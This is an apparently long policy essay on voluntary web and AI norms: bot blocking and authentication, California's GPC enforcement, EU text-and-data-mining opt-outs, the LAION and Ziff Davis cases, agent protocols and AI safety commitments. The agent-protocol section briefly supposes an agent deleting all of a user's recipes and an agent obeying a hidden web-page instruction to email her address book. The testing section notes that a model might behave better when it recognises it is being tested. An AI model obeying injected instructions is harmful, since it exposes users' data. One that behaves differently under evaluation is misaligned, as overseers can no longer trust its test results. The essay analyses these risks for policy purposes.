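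Websites could enforce their terms without a gatekeeper. Under its charter, the Web Bot Auth group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and any server can check a signature for itself. Chowdhury's software checks signatures and handles prices and receipts, adding between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request. But a website's owner would have to install and maintain it, whereas Cloudflare's controls come with its free plan.

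Lee and Becker also concede that a system built on known identities may not work for people who need to stay anonymous. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for a site to separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how much they fetch, without learning who sent each request. This would suit a reporter reading the site of a company she is investigating. The proposal is an individual draft, and someone would still have to decide which bots are wanted.

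### Whether blocking replaces the request

Blocking works best on crawlers that identify themselves, and self-identification is also a voluntary norm. If crawlers that signed their requests were only refused, their operators would have little reason to sign. A network therefore has to offer bots that identify themselves something in return, such as access for search or a price for training, and it needs a published preference that states what they may do with the page. Blocking then supports the norm by making identification more worthwhile for operators.

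Blocking gives sites little leverage over the largest search companies. When the blogger chooses "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare still gives her recipe to Googlebot, and as Rijo points out, she depends on Google to honour her preference. If Google broke its word, she could switch to "Block", but she would lose her place in its search results, so Google can be fairly sure that few sites will do that.

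Cloudflare's reporting condition could matter more here than its power to block. If Google had to list the pages it made available for training, the blogger could check whether her recipe was on the list, although she would have to rely on Google's own account. In August, PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) found that no major operator offered such a list.

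## When law gives a voluntary signal force

California can fine companies that ignore Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal much like Do Not Track. Cloudflare has no such power over the owners of the crawlers it blocks from websites. Comparing GPC with Do Not Track is probably the best available test of what legal force adds to a voluntary request, although the two signals also differed in other ways.

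### A browser signal with fines behind it

A browser with GPC switched on adds a header, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to its requests. Like Do Not Track, the header blocks nothing. But the California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising, and California's regulators treat the header as such a request. Someone who turns on GPC opts out at every website she visits without finding each one's form. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey as other states where businesses had to respect the signal by November 2025.

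The California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* traces the 2022 case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora to a sweep of companies that appeared to be ignoring GPC. Sephora had passed customers' data to other companies for analytics and advertising. According to a table of settlements by the law firm Lowenstein (2026), the Attorney General counted this as a sale, which Sephora had not disclosed and did not stop when it received the signal. Other cases followed, most of which also involved further violations.

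| Company | Date | Penalty | Alleged fault involving the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Didn't process GPC requests |
| Disney | 2026 | $2.75 million | Didn't properly treat GPC as an opt-out |
| Polaris | 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Didn't honour opt-out signals |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Didn't process signals or tell customers how it handled them |

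Regulators have become more demanding over time. WilmerHale's *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement* explains that Disney's opt-out form stopped some of its own advertising, but the company kept sharing data with outside advertising companies. Many of its television apps had no opt-out. Mondaq's *California Attorney General Settles CCPA Enforcement Action Against Disney* reports that when a logged-in customer's browser sends an opt-out signal, the settlement requires Disney to apply it to her whole account, which includes her television viewing.

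The fines are small for companies of this size, but the orders that come with them can cost more. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, says FedEx must list its online trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reports a stricter order against Filson, a clothing retailer. Filson has 30 days to stop all device-based sales of Californians' data to advertising technology companies, and can't resume until it certifies that it meets detailed requirements. Its fine was only $217,987, because it couldn't afford one in the millions. In the compliance condition, the order removed V, the value of the forbidden use.

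Regulators can also detect many breaches from outside the company, by turning on the signal and using a browser to see which other companies a page contacts. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes the case of Polaris, a vehicle maker, in which CalPrivacy saw a "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel. Contact with an advertising network proved little under Do Not Track, because the network could still collect some data for permitted purposes, but under California law, sending the data to an advertising company can itself be the breach.

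These cases are a poor guide to how many websites comply, since regulators choose whom to investigate. Researchers have had to combine several kinds of evidence. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) checks for an opt-out link, tests how a site handles GPC, examines its privacy policy, and estimates whether the law covers the business. It also describes an earlier survey of a million websites that compared visits from California and Massachusetts. Some sites had built the opt-out link but showed it only to Californians, withholding it from people they had no legal duty to offer it to.

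Some businesses still do not comply where the law applies. In September 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that California and other states had found businesses refusing to honour opt-outs, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. FedEx and Hertz settled more than four years after Sephora did.

From January 2027 California's Opt Me Out Act will extend the duty to browser makers, requiring browsers operating in the state to offer an easy way to send an opt-out signal. Users will still decide whether to send it, which should avoid a repeat of the quarrel over Microsoft's Do Not Track default. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would recognise GPC by name and require websites to check for the signal before loading trackers used to sell or share data. The rules would also clarify how the signal applies to cookie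 syncing, in which companies match their separate identifiers for the same browser. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

### What else had changed since Do Not Track

GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was. It mainly limits what a site passes to others, so a newspaper that receives it can still record what readers do on the newspaper's own site. The W3C group had argued for years over what "tracking" meant, while GPC's designers could rely on a statute to define "sell" and, soon after, "share".

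Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed Global Privacy Control (GPC) with the support of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, Mozilla, Brave, DuckDuckGo and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among others. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* lists no advertising trade association among GPC's supporters. The W3C had tried to persuade advertising networks to agree to Do Not Track, which would cost them money, but GPC's backers didn't need the networks' agreement.

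The duty also falls on well-known companies such as Disney and Hertz, whereas most users couldn't name the networks that ignored Do Not Track. When CalPrivacy announced the Hertz fine, its acting head of enforcement warned that companies can't "shift responsibility to others" and must make sure opt-outs are passed along. A well-known retailer has a reputation to protect and can put pressure on its advertising suppliers.

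The law produced some of these differences, since it supplied the definitions and made the retailer responsible. Support from publishers and browser makers might have come without it. The opt-out links that disappeared outside California are better evidence of the law's effect, because the company and website stayed the same and only the visitor's location changed. But this evidence is indirect, because it concerns links rather than browser signals.

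### Europe's opt-out from text and data mining

In the European Union, a website owner's refusal can decide whether an AI company's copying is legal. Text and data mining means analysing works automatically to find patterns, trends and correlations. It usually involves copying the works, which normally requires permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, and copyright holders can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the copyright holder has reserved that right.

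Article 4(3) requires that reservation to be made expressly and in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for material published online. Suppose the food blogger publishes her plum cake recipe in Germany and holds the copyright in its text. A company may copy the page for mining if she says nothing, but if she makes a valid reservation, the same copying infringes her copyright unless another exception covers it. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the AIPREF editor Paul Keller, notes that European courts have so far consistently treated the use of works for AI training as a form of text and data mining.

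The EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, wherever they train their models. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains.

Such a fine could change the compliance condition considerably. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would lose €30 million by obeying opt-outs. The maximum fine is €600 million, so obeying pays if the chance of being caught and fined in full is above 5 percent, even if ignoring opt-outs wouldn't damage the company's access or reputation. A fine of about €3 million, close to what FedEx paid, wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain. But 5 percent may still be hard to reach, because outsiders can't see what a company trains on. The AI Act helps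 a little by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content.

### What signatories of the EU code promised

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise that their crawlers will read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies. They also promise to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used by copyright holders.

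The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta said in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the AI Act and have to show in some other way that they meet them. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later.

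These companies have promised a regulator that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, so for them it is more than a request. The promise covers only fetching, though. If the blogger disallows GPTBot, OpenAI has to keep it off her site, but she hasn't told anyone what they may do with copies of her posts they get elsewhere.

The AI Act's duty also doesn't apply to everyone who handles the data. Wolters Kluwer points out that LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training, isn't a model provider under the Act, so the Act's fines don't apply to its datasets.

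### The LAION case

LAION is also the defendant in Germany's leading case on what counts as a valid opt-out. In 2021 it took a list of web addresses from an American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each image matched its description. It kept the addresses and descriptions of those that matched, 5.85 billion pairs, but not the images. One of the images it downloaded was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, on the website of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued for copyright infringement.

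The case therefore concerns a ban written in ordinary English, not a line in robots.txt. Germany's copyright act is stricter than the directive on this point, because a reservation for works available online counts only if it is machine-readable.

Hamburg's regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work scientific research, where an opt-out has no effect. It also suggested that the agency's written opt-out might be machine-readable, since language models can interpret ordinary text. If higher courts agreed, a website could opt out by putting a sentence in its terms of use, and AI developers would have to find and interpret such sentences on millions of sites.

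The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, upheld the result on 10 December 2025 but took a different view of the notice, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). In its view, software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the protected work automatically. The agency's terms didn't mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban covered it. Kneschke hadn't shown that programs could do this in the second half of 2021. The court therefore found that the general mining exception, as well as the research exception, covered the copying.

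Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying done in 2025, when language models were widely available. A notice could thus become valid with its wording unchanged because software had improved. Robots.txt seems to fit the appeal court's test better, because programs have acted on it automatically since the 1990s. It is less clear whether a ban on crawling also counts as a reservation against mining.

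Courts elsewhere in Europe have set different requirements. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that no single technical standard was required, but automated systems had to be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted that a ban in a public web page's data policy could be enough. Neither case was about AI training.

Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's summary of the dispute. At the hearing on 3 September 2026, Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining requires large amounts of data, so comparing one picture with one caption doesn't qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said that downloading the picture was a reproduction, which left the question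 of whether an exception allowed it. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that he also said the court must refer any unresolved question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. The decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

Even a flawless opt-out might not have helped Kneschke. If the judges agree that LAION is a research organisation, it was free to copy the photograph whatever the agency wrote, even though commercial developers can use the resulting dataset. The appeal court did not object to that commercial access, reasoning that openly published data is available to companies too.

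### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

The US case does concern robots.txt. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, said that after it disallowed GPTBot, the crawler's activity increased on some of its sites. It sued under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A password is the obvious example of such a measure, and Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was another.

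Judge Sidney Stein rejected this argument on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor has to apply information, a process or a treatment to get in. A crawler can get past robots.txt simply by disregarding the request, "impertinently", as Stein put it in a passage quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog. Courthouse News quotes him comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which doesn't control access to a lawn.

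Stein also dismissed an unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI because federal copyright law displaces it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). He refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and about how OpenAI understood robots.txt (Stein, *Opinion & Order*, 2025). Other claims survived, including one that ChatGPT's output harms the Mashable trademark.

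The ruling is consistent with the RFC's own description of robots.txt, and it may strengthen the case for technical blocking. A crawler that disguises itself to get past Cloudflare does more than ignore a request, so a publisher might have a better claim against the crawler's owner, though Stein didn't decide that question.

He also didn't decide whether OpenAI may train on articles without permission. That depends largely on fair use, the American rule allowing some unlicensed copying. If training is fair use, a publisher's refusal generally doesn't make it illegal, and if it isn't, developers need permission even from publishers that never wrote a robots.txt file. An opt-out therefore matters less in American copyright law than in Europe, where it can turn legal copying into infringement. In November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling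 in the wider litigation against OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Refusing AI without leaving search

Copyright law can penalise a company for ignoring a refusal, but publishers also need to be able to refuse without losing their readers. If the blogger has to leave Google's search results to keep her recipe out of its AI answers, she will probably let Google use it. This is a competition issue, and publishers have taken it to several competition authorities.

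The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025 under the EU's rules against abuse of a dominant position. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse while still appearing in search. The European Publishers Council and the German rights organisation Corint Media had already complained. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI summaries while staying in ordinary search results.

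Google launched its AI summaries in France on 22 July 2026, and twenty days later an alliance of French newspapers complained to the national competition authority. Rijo (2026), in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*, reports that the same authority had just ordered Meta to resume negotiations with publishers in good faith and to hand over data on payments within 15 days. The authority can evidently act much faster than the courts have in the LAION case. But that order was about paying publishers, and separating AI answers from search is harder to order.

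A remedy of this kind would reduce what a publisher loses by stating a preference, though it wouldn't directly change what a company loses by ignoring one. Google already has a voluntary control for AI summaries in its Search Console, but it lasts only as long as Google chooses to keep it. A regulator could require Google to keep the control and could check that refusing AI summaries doesn't lower a site's ranking, which outsiders can't easily test.

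The regulator would also have to say where search ends and an AI answer begins. AIPREF has been arguing about that since 2025.

### Why legal stakes make agreement harder

The law helped create AIPREF. Cooper explains that the group's work grew partly out of the drafting of the EU code. Companies that promise to respect machine-readable preferences need to know which ones count, and copyright holders need a form that developers can't claim to have misunderstood. LAION similarly argued in court that automated mining can respect opt-outs only if software can find, interpret and correctly classify them, which requires common terms.

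But the code also made losing an argument in the group more consequential. IETF standards are normally voluntary, but if AIPREF's vocabulary becomes one, signatories of the code may have to follow it in Europe. A company that would not have minded a broad definition of AI Use in a voluntary document now has reason to oppose it, and a publisher has reason to insist on one.

AIPREF's arguments over both automated processing and AI Use stemmed partly from European law. Keller has also pointed out that the same signal would have different effects in different countries because national laws differ so much. An opt-out with a clear legal status in Germany might have almost none in the United States.

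The legal stakes can't fully explain the deadlock, because the Do Not Track group also deadlocked and no law made its text binding. In both groups, companies stood to lose money if a broad definition prevailed. The comparison is imperfect because legislators were also considering rules for Do Not Track, but it suggests that the prospect of losing money is enough to stall a group. A legal duty makes that loss more likely.

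California avoided much of this problem by defining the terms in law. Its legislature defined selling in 2018 and its voters added a definition of sharing through a ballot initiative in 2020, so GPC only has to carry the request. Companies have until 20 January to object to CalPrivacy's new rules, and the agency can then decide over their objections. The EU left more of the definition to standards bodies and industry practice, so participants brought the political dispute into a working group that can't overrule objectors by vote.

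A drawback of California's approach is that legislators or voters can choose a bad definition and may take years to correct it. The approach also works best when the forbidden act is fairly easy to describe. Selling a customer's data to an advertiser is easier to describe than using a web page in an AI system, which even the engineers in AIPREF have struggled to define.

Meanwhile, other groups have published their own vocabularies. Besides Cloudflare's Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing, Keller lists several protocols, two of them designed for the European opt-out. In late 2025 the Commission was consulting on which protocols to put on a list that model providers would have to respect. A list could reduce the confusion without waiting for the IETF, but it also gives each protocol's backers a reason to lobby for their own. Keller's larger worry is that without an open standard, machine-readable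 opt-outs will become the basis for a new layer of intermediaries that charge for access to the open web.

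## Agent protocols and AI safety commitments

AI companies have agreed quickly on some matters outside crawling. Since late 2024, most of the large ones have adopted common protocols for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Many of the same companies have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities and protect those models from theft, but their record of keeping these promises is much less consistent.

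### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. Suppose the food blogger wants a chatbot to plan dinners from her recipe database. She puts a small program called an MCP server in front of the database. When the chatbot connects, it requests a list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs. One tool might be `search_recipes`, which needs an ingredient. When she asks for a dessert with plums, the model chooses that tool, the chatbot sends the request, and the server returns the matching recipes for the model to read.

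Ten AI applications and fifty tools could need 500 connectors without a common protocol, but only 60 implementations with MCP, because each application and each tool implements the protocol once.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. An agent publishes an agent card, which describes what it can do and how to reach it. The blogger's dinner planner could read the card of a supermarket's agent, see that it takes orders, and send it a shopping list, even if different companies had built the two agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside apps.

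### Companies released the code first

Both protocols began at companies rather than in a standards body, and developers could try them before any committee had discussed them. David Soria Parra proposed MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and they built it in a few months. Their employer, Anthropic, published it as open source that November. Google launched A2A in April 2025.

MCP spread very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same package again each time they build a program. But use has also grown, and ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's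 *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

The published figures for A2A are mostly counts of supporters. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations grew from just over 50 to more than 150 in a year. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into their cloud platforms, which is better evidence of adoption, since an organisation can support a protocol without using it much.

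Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic gave MCP to the new foundation in December 2025, when the protocol already worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2025). Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Companies that build on a competitor's protocol risk the competitor changing it to suit itself, and a neutral owner reduces that risk.

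The new owner isn't neutral in the way the IETF is. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", and the IETF sells no such seats. The money buys a say in the foundation, but MCP's maintainers still run the protocol under rules that let anyone propose a change.

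The coordination game would predict all this. IBM had its own protocol for communication between agents, but merged it into Google's A2A only four months after its launch.

### What the IETF and the W3C have begun

IETF participants held a side meeting on agent standards in Montreal in November 2025, and a session in March 2026 to sort out who was working on what. In Vienna that July, they discussed whether to form a working group for a protocol that would track a task as it passes between several agents. The protocol would operate at a layer below MCP and A2A. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record the shows of hands that the chairs asked for.

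| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people wanted a group with this charter even though they had just rejected its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, thought people shouldn't take the question of whether the scope was correct to mean whether it was complete.

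The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal. More than three times as many people offered to work on documents as offered to write software, whereas MCP and A2A had software from the start. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already keep track of context at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. The IETF can't make them, and the chairs said the group could coordinate with that work but not direct it. One proponent reported that someone from MCP had suggested changes to the charter, which is some sign of cooperation.

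The W3C's work began in community groups, which anyone can join and whose reports are not W3C standards. One formed in 2025 to discuss agent protocols. Another has drafted WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

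### A valid message can still do harm

Suppose the blogger's MCP server also has a tool for deleting recipes. She asks her agent to tidy up the old plum recipes, and it deletes all of them. Every message it sent may still have followed the protocol. An agent could also read a web page with a hidden instruction to email her address book to a stranger, and obey it with a valid tool call.

MCP's specification says applications should get a user's consent before calling a tool, but it also states that the protocol can't enforce such rules. A company that skips the consent step still has a working product, and customers may prefer it because it interrupts them less. A2A has signed agent cards, which let one agent check who published another's card. Like the signatures from the Web Bot Auth group, they prove identity but don't show how an agent will behave.

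The charter discussed in Vienna put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected that a protocol could at least carry audit signals, so that applications could detect misuse such as fake calls. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an audit is useful only if someone can tell who was responsible for an agent, and that agents' credentials expire. A lasting record of ownership would raise p, the chance of detection in the compliance condition. An agent protocol could therefore support a norm of restraint even if the norm were not part of the protocol, but the proponents expected other IETF groups to handle identity and authorisation.

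### Three sets of promises

Safety commitments deal with conduct directly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises were to

- have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
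- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define which risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could both keep the promise while accepting very different risks.

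The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, results in a standard format, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have a way of shutting down models they control, including during training, although the text doesn't specify when they should use it. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

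Official copies of the Paris declaration on AI differ in their wording and in the governments and companies they name. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to the same sentence. The Canadian page names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch page names nine of each and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the list as still open, which accounts for the extra governments but not the missing company. By contrast, the IETF never alters an RFC after publication, so everyone who implements one works from the same text.

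### How well companies kept the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

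The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but its company scores can't add up to that.)

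A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This matters most for the security of model weights, because publishing the details of a defence can help thieves. Scores could also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

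The details fit the compliance condition fairly well. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

It is harder to say whether the promises caused any of this. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fit the commitments. The comparison of MANRS members with other networks had the same weakness.

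### Seoul and the frameworks that followed

Wang and colleagues didn't score the Seoul commitments, but in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the summit. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or said at what point they would pause development. The grades apply only to the documents and don't show whether companies follow them.

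Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI revised its own in April 2025 to say that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

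Both changes are what you would expect from companies in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that holds back alone loses business and may not make the world much safer if its rivals carry on. When companies face the same choice repeatedly, a conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one, but only if they can see what the others do. Otherwise, OpenAI could lower its own requirements because it wrongly believes a competitor has cut corners.

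### Five differences from a protocol

| | Agent protocols | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the text | Defines each message and its fields | Often leaves terms such as "appropriate" to the company |
| Test of conformity | Connect two programs and see whether they work | No agreed test, so researchers write their own |
| Outside visibility | The other side notices a failure at once | Outsiders mostly see what the company publishes |
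| Gain from deviating | Usually none, since the connection fails | An earlier release, lower costs or an edge over rivals |
| Cost of being caught | Loss of the connection | Bad publicity, and penalties where a law applies |

Wang's two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations, nearly a quarter, and the team blamed much of this on the White House's vague wording. The commitments' scope was also unclear. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched the leading ones. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than a company's own previous best.

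One commitment, labelling AI-generated media, already has a technical standard. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a format for recording the origin and edit history of image and sound files. This commitment had the highest average score, 92 percent. Half the companies make no audio or image models and got most of the points automatically, but the eight that do averaged 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment. Six of the eight sit on C2PA's steering committee.

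This is the best evidence in the study that a written standard helps companies keep a promise. But labelling a picture also takes a developer little money or effort and doesn't delay a release. A standard for pausing a profitable model would be a much harder test.

### A promise to test before release

Suppose a company promises to "test advanced models for dangerous abilities before release". It finishes a model in March, offers a preview to the public in April, completes its tests in May and officially launches the model in June. The company can say it kept its promise because the preview wasn't a release, while a critic can object that the public had the model for a month before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

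In a similar case in 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March as an experimental version and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute was about publishing test results, not whether Google had run the tests, but it also depended partly on what counts as a release.

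A standards body could settle much of this by writing a more precise commitment. It might define "release" as the first day anyone other than the company and an independent evaluator can use the model. At least 30 days before release, the evaluator must receive the same version and run a named set of tests. The evaluator must then publish the model's identifier, the date and the results. Outsiders could check most of this from the evaluator's record and the launch date.

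Invented numbers can illustrate how much an exact promise would help. Suppose keeping the promise costs the company 32, with 30 from a month's delay and 2 from the tests. If it skips the tests and gets caught, it loses 100 in business and reputation. Under the vague promise, the chance of getting caught might be 0.2, for an expected loss of 20, so skipping the tests is cheaper. Under the exact promise, the chance might be 0.9, for an expected loss of 90, so testing is cheaper. But if customers hardly care and the company would lose only 25, skipping the tests is cheaper even if it is certain to be caught.

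The exact promise still has gaps. The company could change the model after the evaluation, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. And the company could run every test, learn that the model is dangerous, and release it anyway, because it promised only to test. The Seoul commitments did say what should follow from a bad result, but they let each company set its own threshold for what counted as one.

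The standard's choice of tests also matters. In Wang's study, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the White House text, from chemical weapons to bias. A company with narrower tests could still honestly say that it had tested its model.

### Can standards bodies carry safety norms?

Peter Cihon argued early on, in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that international standards could spread good practice well beyond the companies and countries that wrote them. Customers may demand certification, governments can write a standard into their purchasing rules, and trade agreements push countries to use international standards in place of their own. Shared standards might also help rival companies and states trust each other's safety claims.

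Cihon had in mind bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) more than the IETF. Companies often pay auditors to certify that they comply with ISO standards. He also warned that bodies like ISO might neglect the risks of advanced AI unless researchers from the leading laboratories took part.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for managing AI systems in 2023, and several large AI companies have been certified under it. The Paris Call asks for "common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies". Commercial demand could partly make up for the lack of penalties in voluntary AI safety commitments, since a developer without a certificate would lose business from a bank that buys only from certified developers.

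But the ISO certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risks, not that any particular model is safe. Writing a standard for the model itself is harder because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure many dangerous abilities. Developers also release new models every few months, while AIPREF has spent nearly two years working out what three words mean. A test that a working group chose in January might be too easy for the models on sale by the time it became a standard.

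The developers would also strongly influence the text. They employ most of the people who know how to test the largest models, and they would bear the cost of complying with a strict rule. A standards body needs them to take part, but most of the people a dangerous model would harm are absent from the process. The Do Not Track group faced a similar imbalance. When it chose the stricter text anyway, the advertising networks declined to use it.

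A standards body could probably do a lot about the first three rows of the table (the wording, the test and what outsiders can see). The gain from deviating and the consequences of being caught depend on customers, competitors and governments. Governments can make the promises binding, as the EU's code of practice partly does by tying them to the AI Act. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. If their countries pass such laws, someone will have to define "test" and "release" in enough detail for a court to apply the definitions. Companies would then fight over those definitions much as they have fought over AI Use.
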